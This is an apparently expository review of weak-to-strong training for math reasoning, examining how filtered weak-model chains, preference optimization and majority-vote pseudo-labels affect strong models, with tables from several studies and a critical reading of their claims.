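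| Dataset | Weak model | Weak model's chains | Strong model's own chains | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 77.3% | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 71.5% | 80.1% | 85.1% |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 85.7% | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 34.8% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
| MATH | Gemma-2b | 34.2% | 31.6% | 38.4% |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 38.8% | 33.6% | 39.6% |

The exception is Llama2-7b on MATH, which Yang and colleagues put down to the small training set.

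The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are two ways to write a solution, and a model either always uses the first or picks one at random each time. On an easy question, the first way works 90% of the time and the second 50%. On a hard question, the first works 5% of the time and the second 40%.

| | First way only | Half and half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question, one attempt | 90% | 70% |
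| Hard question, one attempt | 5% | 22.5% |
| Average, one attempt | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| Easy question, at least one of ten | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Hard question, at least one of ten | 40% | 92% |
| Average, at least one of ten | 70% | 96% |

Alternating lowers accuracy on the easy question, but this no longer matters with ten attempts. On the hard question, a model that repeats an unsuitable approach wastes most of its attempts.

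To check whether their models behave like this, Yang and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each question from two second-round models, with Llama2-7b as the weak model. They counted two solutions as distinct if the overlap in wording was below a set threshold. The model trained only on its own chains wrote essentially the same solution ten times on 37% of the questions, compared with 8% for the model trained on both. The averages calculated from their published counts are 2.3 distinct solutions per question for the first model and 4.2 for the second.

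Different wording doesn't always mean a different method, so this supports the explanation without proving it. The mixed set also has twice as many solutions per question, so the amount of training differs.

One right answer among ten isn't useful by itself to someone who can't tell which one it is. Yang and colleagues next try to use the variety in the answers to improve the model's single attempts.

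### Rejected solutions as negative examples

Supervised fine-tuning can only teach a model to reproduce solutions. *Preference optimization* uses pairs of solutions to the same question and trains the model to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Yang and colleagues build the pairs without gold answers, starting from the final model trained on both kinds of chain:

1. The model writes ten solutions to each question.
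2. If the most common answer has a vote share of at least 60%, a program treats it as correct. Otherwise it drops the question.
3. If the weak model's original answer differs from this one, the weak solution becomes the rejected example. One of the strong model's solutions with the majority answer becomes the chosen one.
4. If the weak model's answer is the same, the weak solution becomes the chosen example, and one of the strong model's minority solutions becomes the rejected one.

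In the roommates example, the strong model mostly answers 25, so a solution ending in 25 becomes the chosen example and the weak solution that ignores "twice" becomes the rejected one. This uses a solution the agreement filter would have thrown away. If the strong model mostly answered 15 instead, a correct weak solution would become the rejected example.

Yang and colleagues tried two training methods. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the loss for a chosen solution $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ is

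$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ the probability before this training began, $\beta$ a setting, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two terms counts, so the loss can fall even if the chosen solution becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. The other method, ORPO, combines a similar comparison with the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen solution, which discourages this.

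| Dataset | Weak model | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 62.6% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 56.0% | 64.5% | 63.9% |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 68.4% | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 14.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| MATH | Gemma-2b | 14.2% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 14.8% | 13.4% | 17.0% |

On GSM8K, both methods help with every weak model, by up to 8.5 points. That largest gain is measured from the mixed-chain model, which was not the best Gemma-2b student. Compared with the best fine-tuned model for each weak model, preference optimization adds about four points in all three cases. Fine-tuning had added about the same amount over in-context learning with Gemma-2b and Llama2-7b, and a little less than twice as much with Mistral-7b.

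On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy every time, while ORPO always raised it, adding 5 to 11 correct answers. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same weakness in DPO and attributed it to the lack of regularization in its loss. They also tried three values of $\beta$ for ORPO. If test scores influenced which value they chose, that could account for a gain of about a point.

The paper reports that the ORPO models beat the model trained on gold solutions on the two hardest levels of MATH, which make up 262 of the 500 test questions. Over the whole test, the gold-trained model scores higher, with 17.8% against at most 17.0% for the ORPO models. The gold-trained model also used purely supervised training, without preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that label-free pairs are better than pairs made with gold answers.

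The weak model's solutions seem to matter. When Yang and colleagues took both the chosen and the rejected examples from the strong model, with Llama2-7b as the weak model, DPO gave 62.4%, slightly lower than before. With weak solutions in the pairs, it gave 66.2%. They explain that pairs from the strong model alone only contrast its common answers with its rare ones, and it already ranks the common ones higher. They report this test for only one weak model and one training method.

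### OlympicArena

Yang and colleagues used a newer pair of models on OlympicArena, the harder dataset whose 6,020 training questions came without answers. Llama3-8b-instruct taught Llama3-70b, and both date from 2024. The test has 313 questions, so it helps to look at the number of correct answers:

| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 37 | 11.8% |
| Strong model, in-context learning | 27 | 8.6% |
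| Trained on all 6,020 weak solutions | 39 | 12.5% |
| First round, weak model's chains | 40 | 12.8% |
| First round, own chains | 30 | 9.6% |
| First round, both | 35 | 11.2% |
| Second round, weak model's chains | 41 | 13.1% |
| Second round, own chains | 36 | 11.5% |
| Second round, both | 37 | 11.8% |
| After preference optimization | 49 | 15.7% |

The student fine-tuned on the 746 selected weak chains scored 0.32 points higher than the one fine-tuned on the full set, a difference of one question. An eighth of the data seems to have worked equally well, which saves computation but doesn't show that the filter improved the student.

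On OlympicArena, fine-tuning on the strong model's own chains gave worse results than fine-tuning on the weak model's, the reverse of the result with Gemma-2b on GSM8K. The strong model, Llama3-70b, solved fewer OlympicArena problems than the "weak" model, even with examples in its prompt. In both experiments, fine-tuning worked better with chains from the more accurate model.

The model trained with preference optimization answered ten more questions correctly than the model trained on everything, a difference of 3.2 points. The test is so small that the standard error of this difference could be as high as 2.8 points, so the result is encouraging but uncertain.

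### What newer students have shown

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, ran a similar control with Qwen2.5 models. Their weak models had already learned to write long chains through reinforcement learning. Each strong model then learned from all of its weak model's chains on the harder MATH training questions, from only those with correct answers, or from only those with wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues used gold answers to sort the chains, so the middle row of training results shows roughly what a perfect filter would achieve. The scores are averages over four math benchmarks and GPQA:

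| Training set | 1.5B → Math-7B | 7B → 14B | 14B → 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 30.7% | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| All chains | 45.6% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Correct only | 50.8% | 53.2% | 59.8% |
| Wrong only | 43.8% | 50.3% | 55.9% |

Most of the improvement comes without any selection. A perfect filter adds 5.2 points for the smallest student and 1.1 for the largest. It has less to remove in the second case, because the 14B teacher is right on 81% of MATH test problems and the 1.5B teacher on 59%. Even chains with wrong answers give most of the gain, so the students are probably learning a way of working through problems that doesn't depend on getting the answer right. (The paper's text claims that wrong chains beat the full set for the smallest student, but its own table has the opposite.)

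As in the experiments with Llama2-70b, the kind of chain matters, not only its final answer. The 7B student reached 71.2% on MATH when it learned from the 1.5B model, but only 67.2% when it learned from a 32B model without the reinforcement learning, even though that teacher is more than 20 times larger.

Without a filter, the smallest student also beat its teacher, scoring 71.2%, 12 points above the 1.5B model. The larger students improved less on their teachers. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the 32B student scored about 4 points higher than its teacher, and the 14B student scored about the same as its teacher. The teachers had also trained with gold answers, while the untrained scores in the comparison come from students without that kind of training, so the table doesn't show how much in-context learning could have recovered.

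Selection made a clearer difference in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Filtering by vote share added about 5 points on GSM8K for Llama 3 70B and 9 for DeepSeek 67B, again compared with training on all the weak solutions. Yang and colleagues' preliminary tests with Llama3-70b suggest that prompting alone would have produced much of the Llama gain.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues extend the idea of a second round by using each trained student as the teacher for the next and filtering again at every step. They report that this chain works better than training the final student directly from the weakest teacher, though they trained their filter on gold answers to other problems.

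*Allspark* (2026) describes several other recent methods in which the strong model writes its own solutions instead of copying the weak model's. These methods transfer only what the weak model gained from training. One adds a contrast between weak-model token scores to the strong model's scores, then trains the strong model to match the result. This avoids training the strong model to write like the weak one, which held Llama2-70b back when it learned from Gemma-2b. Another method uses the change in the weak model to rescale the strong model's updates, but those updates come from a verifier, so it can't be used without an answer key.

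## What faulty examples do to the trained model

A solution that passes a filter can still have a wrong final answer, or reach the right answer by invalid steps. In the roommates question, a solver who multiplies 5 by 10 and halves the result gets 25, which is correct. If Bob had 12 roommates, the same steps would give 30, but the correct answer would be 29. A filter that compares final answers would accept this solution, and it would count as correct in the filter's precision.

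### Right answers with invalid steps

To see how common such solutions are, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, check the reasoning chains that had passed their agreement filter. They drew up to 1,000 chains from each training set and counted a chain as sound only if GPT-4o found no error in any step. They used GPT-4o only to evaluate the chains, not to select them.

The table shows the results on GSM8K. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns, calculated on the assumption that a chain without errors always ends in the right answer.

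| Weak model | Author of the chains | Right answer | No errors in the steps | Right answer, faulty steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7b | Weak model | 89.8% | 72.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama2-7b | Strong model | 89.8% | 76.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2b | Weak model | 88.0% | 73.1% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2b | Strong model | 88.0% | 73.8% | 14.2% |
| Mistral-7b | Weak model | 92.4% | 80.1% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7b | Strong model | 92.4% | 77.9% | 14.5% |

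In all six sets, more chains reach a right answer with faulty steps than reach a wrong answer, so even a perfect check of the final answers would remove fewer than half of the faulty chains. On MATH, with Llama2-7b as the weak model, 46% of the selected answers were right, but only 32% of the weak model's chains and 39% of the strong model's were free of errors.

These figures depend on how accurately GPT-4o judges the solutions. It is prompted to identify the errors "that led to the incorrect solution" before it gives a verdict. This wording implies that the solution is wrong, so GPT-4o may report errors that aren't there. The prompt also doesn't include the gold answer, so GPT-4o may miss real errors.

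One result on MATH suggests that GPT-4o misses some errors. With Mistral-7b as the weak model, 25.25% of the strong model's chains had the right answer, yet GPT-4o found no errors in 25.6% of the sample it checked. A chain without errors should end in the right answer, so the second number shouldn't be higher. Sampling chance could explain the small excess, but only if nearly every chain with a right answer also had flawless steps, and only about 84% of such chains did on GSM8K. GPT-4o therefore probably passed some chains that ended in wrong answers.

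Comparisons between sets graded by the same judge are safer than the absolute levels, and they help explain why Llama2-70b usually learned more from its own chains than from the weak model's. When the weak model was Gemma-2b, better steps can't be the reason. Llama2-70b's own chains were error-free only 0.7 points more often, which is less than the sampling error, but training on them gave a score 16.3 points higher. When the weak model was Llama2-7b, Llama2-70b's own chains had more accurate steps, by 4 points, and training on them gave a score 8.0 points higher.

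Yang and colleagues overstate how clearly their results show that training on chains with relatively low step accuracy works better, a finding they call counterintuitive. The strong model's chains had less accurate steps in only one of six comparisons, with Mistral-7b on GSM8K, and there the two kinds of chain worked about equally well as training data. Their explanation, that a model learns more easily from solutions close to its own way of writing, is most convincing for Gemma-2b. One could test this directly by having Llama2-70b rewrite Gemma-2b's chains in its own words without correcting any mistakes. If the explanation is right, training on the rewritten chains should work much better than training on the originals.

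Selecting chains by their steps as well as their answers may help only a little. Yang and colleagues report limited gains from supervising individual steps in early experiments, which they attribute to errors and noise at the step level. Comparing two models' steps is also harder than comparing their numerical answers, because two correct solutions can take different steps.

People have graded steps too, on a small scale. In *MILES*, Tong and Gong (2026) used AIME 2025 problems on which repeated solutions from GPT-4.1-mini agreed. Graders scored single steps from 0 to 2 without knowing whether the final answer was right. Steps averaged 1.85 for correctness on problems with a right answer and 1.40 on problems with a wrong one. Solutions with right answers thus had mostly but not entirely correct steps, and solutions with wrong answers still contained a lot of correct reasoning.

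### When wrong labels cancel out

No filter removes every wrong answer, so it matters whether the harm depends on how many labels are wrong or on what the wrong labels have in common. Wilson and colleagues studied this question for reinforcement learning that uses majority votes as pseudo-labels.

In their setup, the model writes 16 solutions to each question. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it matches the target answer and 0 otherwise. Let $A_{ij}$ be the reward of solution $j$ to question $i$, minus the average reward for that question. The question contributes

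$$g_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla \log \pi(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

to the update, where $\nabla \log \pi(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make solution $y_{ij}$ more likely. Solutions with an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. The full update is the sum of $g_i$ over all questions in the batch. The *gold update* uses the gold answer as the target and the *vote update* uses the most common answer, so the two differ only on questions where the vote is wrong.

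Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of every solution once, compressed it to 65,536 numbers, and reweighted the same gradients for each kind of reward. Any difference between two updates therefore comes from the labels, not the choice of solutions. They compared the directions of the updates by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and $-1$ for opposite ones.

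Even two gold updates don't agree well if they come from different questions. Their cosine was between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model, because most of a question's gradient is specific to that question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into two halves and corrected for this noise with

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

Here $X$ is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, $Y$ is the cosine between the two gold updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between the two vote updates. The result estimates how closely the vote and gold updates would agree on an infinitely large batch.

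The estimate of $c_\infty$ was within 0.013 of 1 for all five models tested (Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and each confidence interval included 1. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The votes were not especially accurate. When training of Qwen3-4B-Base began, the most common answer was right on only 34% of the questions.

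Wrong votes do so little damage because all questions share the same parameters, so the gradients from other questions can outweigh a wrong label. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update based on the votes still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of them.

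#### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage alone does little harm, since it works like a lower learning rate. The other part, $E_\perp$, is the *misdirection*. If $R$ is its length divided by the length of the gold update, then

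$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R^2}}.$$

Their Proposition 2 gives the size of $R$. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have a wrong majority. Each wrong label adds an error to the update, and only the part of this error at right angles to the gold update counts here. Let $s_e$ be the typical length of these errors and $s_g$ the typical length of a question's gold gradient. Let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ be their average alignments, which are 0 if the vectors for different questions have nothing in common. Then

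$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

The formula follows from how vectors add. If $n$ vectors have typical length $s$ and average alignment $\rho$, the squared length of their sum is $ns^2(1+(n-1)\rho)$. The length therefore grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ when the vectors are unrelated, because they partly cancel, but eventually grows in proportion to $n$ when they are aligned. Applying this to the $\varepsilon B$ errors and the $B$ gold gradients and taking the ratio gives the proposition.

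Take a batch of 256 questions, 30% of them with wrong labels. Let the gold alignment be 0.022, which is what Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with a correct majority. Assume that errors and gold gradients have the same typical length and that there is no shrinkage. If the errors are unrelated to each other,

$$R^2 = \frac{0.3}{1+255\times 0.022} = \frac{0.3}{6.61} \approx 0.045, \qquad \cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.045}} \approx 0.98.$$

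If the errors have an alignment of 0.045 instead,

$$R^2 = \frac{0.3\,(1+75.8\times 0.045)}{6.61} \approx 0.20, \qquad \cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.20}} \approx 0.91.$$

An alignment of 0.045 would be hard to notice between any two errors, but it adds up over the nearly 3,000 pairs in a batch with 77 wrong labels. As the batch grows, the cosine approaches 1 if the errors are unrelated but never gets above about 0.92 if they are aligned. Shrinkage lowers the cosine in both cases. At $\beta = 0.5$, the cosine for the batch of 256 would be 0.92 with unrelated errors and 0.75 with aligned ones.

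The errors of real majority votes were nearly unrelated. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, their average alignment was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about what Wilson and colleagues found for random rewards.

#### Random and systematic errors

Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the gold rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on purpose. In one version, they flipped the reward of randomly chosen solutions. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows the noise-corrected cosine with the gold update:

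| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The result for random flips follows from the math. Flipping each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected value of every $A_{ij}$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, so at 30% the expected update has the same direction as the gold update and 40% of its length. The measurement mainly confirms that the method works, and the value at 30% is less reliable than the others because the noise was high.

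Flipping 30% of the rewards by length makes the update point slightly away from the gold update.

These cosines are much lower than the 0.91 in the worked example, although the errors had a similar alignment (0.042 to 0.048). One reason is that the 30% in the example is a share of questions, while the experiment flipped the rewards of 30% of single solutions. With 16 solutions per question, that can affect nearly every question. The example also assumes no shrinkage, whereas a negative cosine is possible only if $\beta$ is greater than 1, which means the corrupted labels reverse the part of the update along the gold direction. Taking rewards away from correct solutions and giving them to incorrect ones can cause this reversal.

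Two less artificial rewards also suggest that the error rate is a poor guide. Using the answer of a randomly chosen solution as the target gave the wrong reward to 19% of the solutions and had a cosine of 0.96. Weighting the vote by the model's confidence gave the wrong reward to more of them, 23%, but had a slightly higher cosine of 0.98. Majority voting was wrong on 7.5% and had a cosine of 1.00. The random choice favors common answers on every question and the weighted vote favors confident ones, so each method's errors have something in common.

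#### What the result leaves open

The comparisons leave out questions on which all 16 solutions had the same gold reward, because the gold update is zero there. This excluded 92 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, including some where the model never found the right answer but the vote can still reward a wrong one. When Wilson and colleagues put the excluded questions back, $R$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75, though the noise-corrected cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985. People who need label-free training because their problems are hard may have many questions that the model never answers correctly.

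The agreement is also local, since it is between two updates to the same model at the same moment. Over a whole training run, gold labels still did better. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base in 64-sample votes on the 500 MATH test problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with gold labels. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with voted labels and 26.2 with gold labels, so training on votes mostly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first try. But of the 66 hardest-level problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct one after that training, which never used their correct answers.

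Part of the difference between the runs may build up slowly. The errors of successive updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold updates, and their sum grew slightly faster than a sum of unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the misdirection of single updates can't fully explain it. They trained only one model, and for few steps.

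Their test of outdated labels is perhaps the most relevant result for selection. They took the model after 20 steps and labeled its new solutions with the original model's majority answers. These labels were right on 33% of the questions, compared with 35% for fresh votes, but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, while fresh votes delivered 98%. A filter that runs once before training produces outdated labels like these.

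A filter may also leave errors that are more aligned than those of majority votes. By this account, an error that two models share on a single question matters little, but a shared habit of overlooking "twice" would matter more, because it affects every question that contains the word and pushes the model the same way each time. An agreement filter removes most wrong answers that the two models don't share, so shared habits may account for more of the errors that remain. Wilson and colleagues didn't measure the alignment of errors in filtered data.

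### Why copying whole chains may be different

In the reinforcement learning setup, a solution gains probability only relative to the model's other solutions to the same question. Supervised fine-tuning makes every accepted solution more likely without comparing it with others, and the solution may come from another model.

A strong model trained on a weak model's solutions may also learn the weak model's habits, such as leaving out intermediate steps. These habits appear in both right and wrong solutions and on most questions, so more data from the same weak model won't average them out. This would explain why Llama2-70b was less accurate after training on even the correct Gemma-2b solutions than it was with prompting.

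Repeating faulty examples may add to the damage. Yang and colleagues train on each chain two or three times, so a wrong chain pushes the parameters in much the same direction each time. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can build up when training returns to the same questions.

The same reasoning gives some grounds for optimism, because a wrong chain isn't wrong at every token. The weak solution to the roommates question's only mistake is leaving out the doubling. Across thousands of chains, the correct parts teach the same general skills, while the mistakes may differ enough to cancel. Experiments would need to test whether they do, because the measured alignments come from reinforcement learning and may not apply to copied chains.

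Fine-tuning on examples that all contain the same kind of fault can teach a model that fault. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model fine-tuned to continue a student's flawed solution without correcting it. The model reached the student's wrong answer 70.2% of the time, more often than any of the models that were only instructed to do so. The training was meant to produce this behavior, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens by accident.

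Some developers avoid the risk by not training on the faulty tokens. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), a model learns to write an answer, criticize it and revise it. The training loss covers the criticism and the revision but leaves out the tokens of a wrong first answer, so the model learns to respond to the wrong answer without learning to write it. The technique requires knowing which first answers are wrong, so it doesn't replace a filter.

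### Fine-tuning on wrong solutions

The most direct test comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose students improved on average even when they learned only from a weaker teacher's wrong chains. Each teacher wrote one chain per question, always choosing the most likely token, and the student went through its set five times. The results on the 500 MATH test problems show more clearly when the wrong chains did harm:

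| Training set | 1.5B → Math-7B | 7B → 14B | 14B → 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 60.2% | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| Wrong only | 70.2% | 78.2% | 83.2% |
| All chains | 71.2% | 78.8% | 83.6% |
| Correct only | 79.0% | 80.8% | 83.8% |

(For the 14B student trained on all chains, another table in the paper has 80.0%.)

The largest student's scores after training on correct chains and on wrong chains differ by three test questions. For the smallest student, the difference is 44 questions, far more than chance would explain. The smallest student also scored 7.8 points lower when trained on all chains than when trained on the correct ones alone, even though the full set includes every correct chain. The wrong chains seem to have undone most of the advantage of the correct ones.

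This weakens the paper's conclusion that correctness "is not essential for effective supervision". A student can learn a lot from wrong chains, and removing them can still make a large difference. The smallest student had the least accurate teacher, so its full set also contained the largest share of wrong chains.

The other benchmarks are harder to interpret because they are small. The largest student averaged 3.9 points more with correct chains than with wrong ones, but about three quarters of that difference comes from six problems on a 40-problem AMC test. On GPQA, the science test, the two smaller students did best with only wrong chains, by about 2.5 points. The three training sets also differ in size and difficulty, since a teacher's wrong chains mostly come from harder questions. Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong chains for the same questions would separate the effect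 of correctness from those of size and difficulty.

Gold answers also matter for the paper's best-known figure. The abstract of the version published at the EACL conference in March 2026 states that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues measure the gain from the teacher's accuracy up to that of a student trained by reinforcement learning with gold answers. The 94% is the smallest student's result on MATH with correct chains only, which takes gold answers to select. With all chains, the figure is

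$$\frac{71.2-59.0}{80.2-59.0} \approx 58\%,$$

and with wrong chains only it is 53%. A user without an answer key could count on the 58%, plus whatever a label-free filter added.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the teacher's solution was well organized but contained a numerical error. Before training, the student gave a wrong answer of 307 tokens. After training, it wrote a well-organized solution of 984 tokens and got the right answer. This fits the idea that students learn what the reasoning chains have in common rather than their individual mistakes, though one example can't establish it.

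*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on model-written chains with wrong final answers could improve math reasoning more than fine-tuning on solutions written by people. The paper suggests that model-written chains are closer to what the student would write itself, much as Yang and colleagues suspect, and that many contain correct steps despite the wrong answer. But the chains came from a model stronger than the student. Their errors were probably rarer and less basic than Gemma-2b's, so the result may not apply to a weak teacher.

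#### A small test with pseudo-labels

These experiments use gold answers to separate right from wrong chains. Tong and Gong select a training set by agreement and compare it with its correct subset, which is closer to the situation of someone with an imperfect filter. Their method, MILES, trains small networks instead of fine-tuning the language model. It stores short instructions for single steps, drawn from solved problems, and the networks choose which one to use on a new problem.

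MILES learns only from problems on which the model's repeated solutions agree. With GPT-4.1-mini, this rule had the following yield and precision:

| Benchmark | Problems kept | Pseudo-labels that are correct | Majority-vote accuracy on all problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (500 problems) | 442 of 500 | 96.8% | 89.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 18 of 30 | 94.4% | 59.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 76.5% | 53.7% |

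On AIME 2025, four of the 17 pseudo-labels were wrong. Tong and Gong trained the selection networks once on all 17 problems and once on only the 13 with correct labels. Accuracy was 60.3% with all 17 and 60.0% with the 13, which is well within the margin of error. They suggest that the four wrong solutions still contained useful steps, consistent with the 1.40 that graders gave such steps, and that removing them left fewer examples to learn from.

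This comparison was unlikely to show a difference. MILES uses the trained networks only on problems where the solutions disagree, 13 of the 30. The full method scored seven points, or about two problems, higher than a version without stored instructions or selection networks, so four bad labels could hardly have lowered the score much. The stored instructions also summarize steps from several solutions, which may filter out some mistakes that a model fine-tuned on complete chains would copy.
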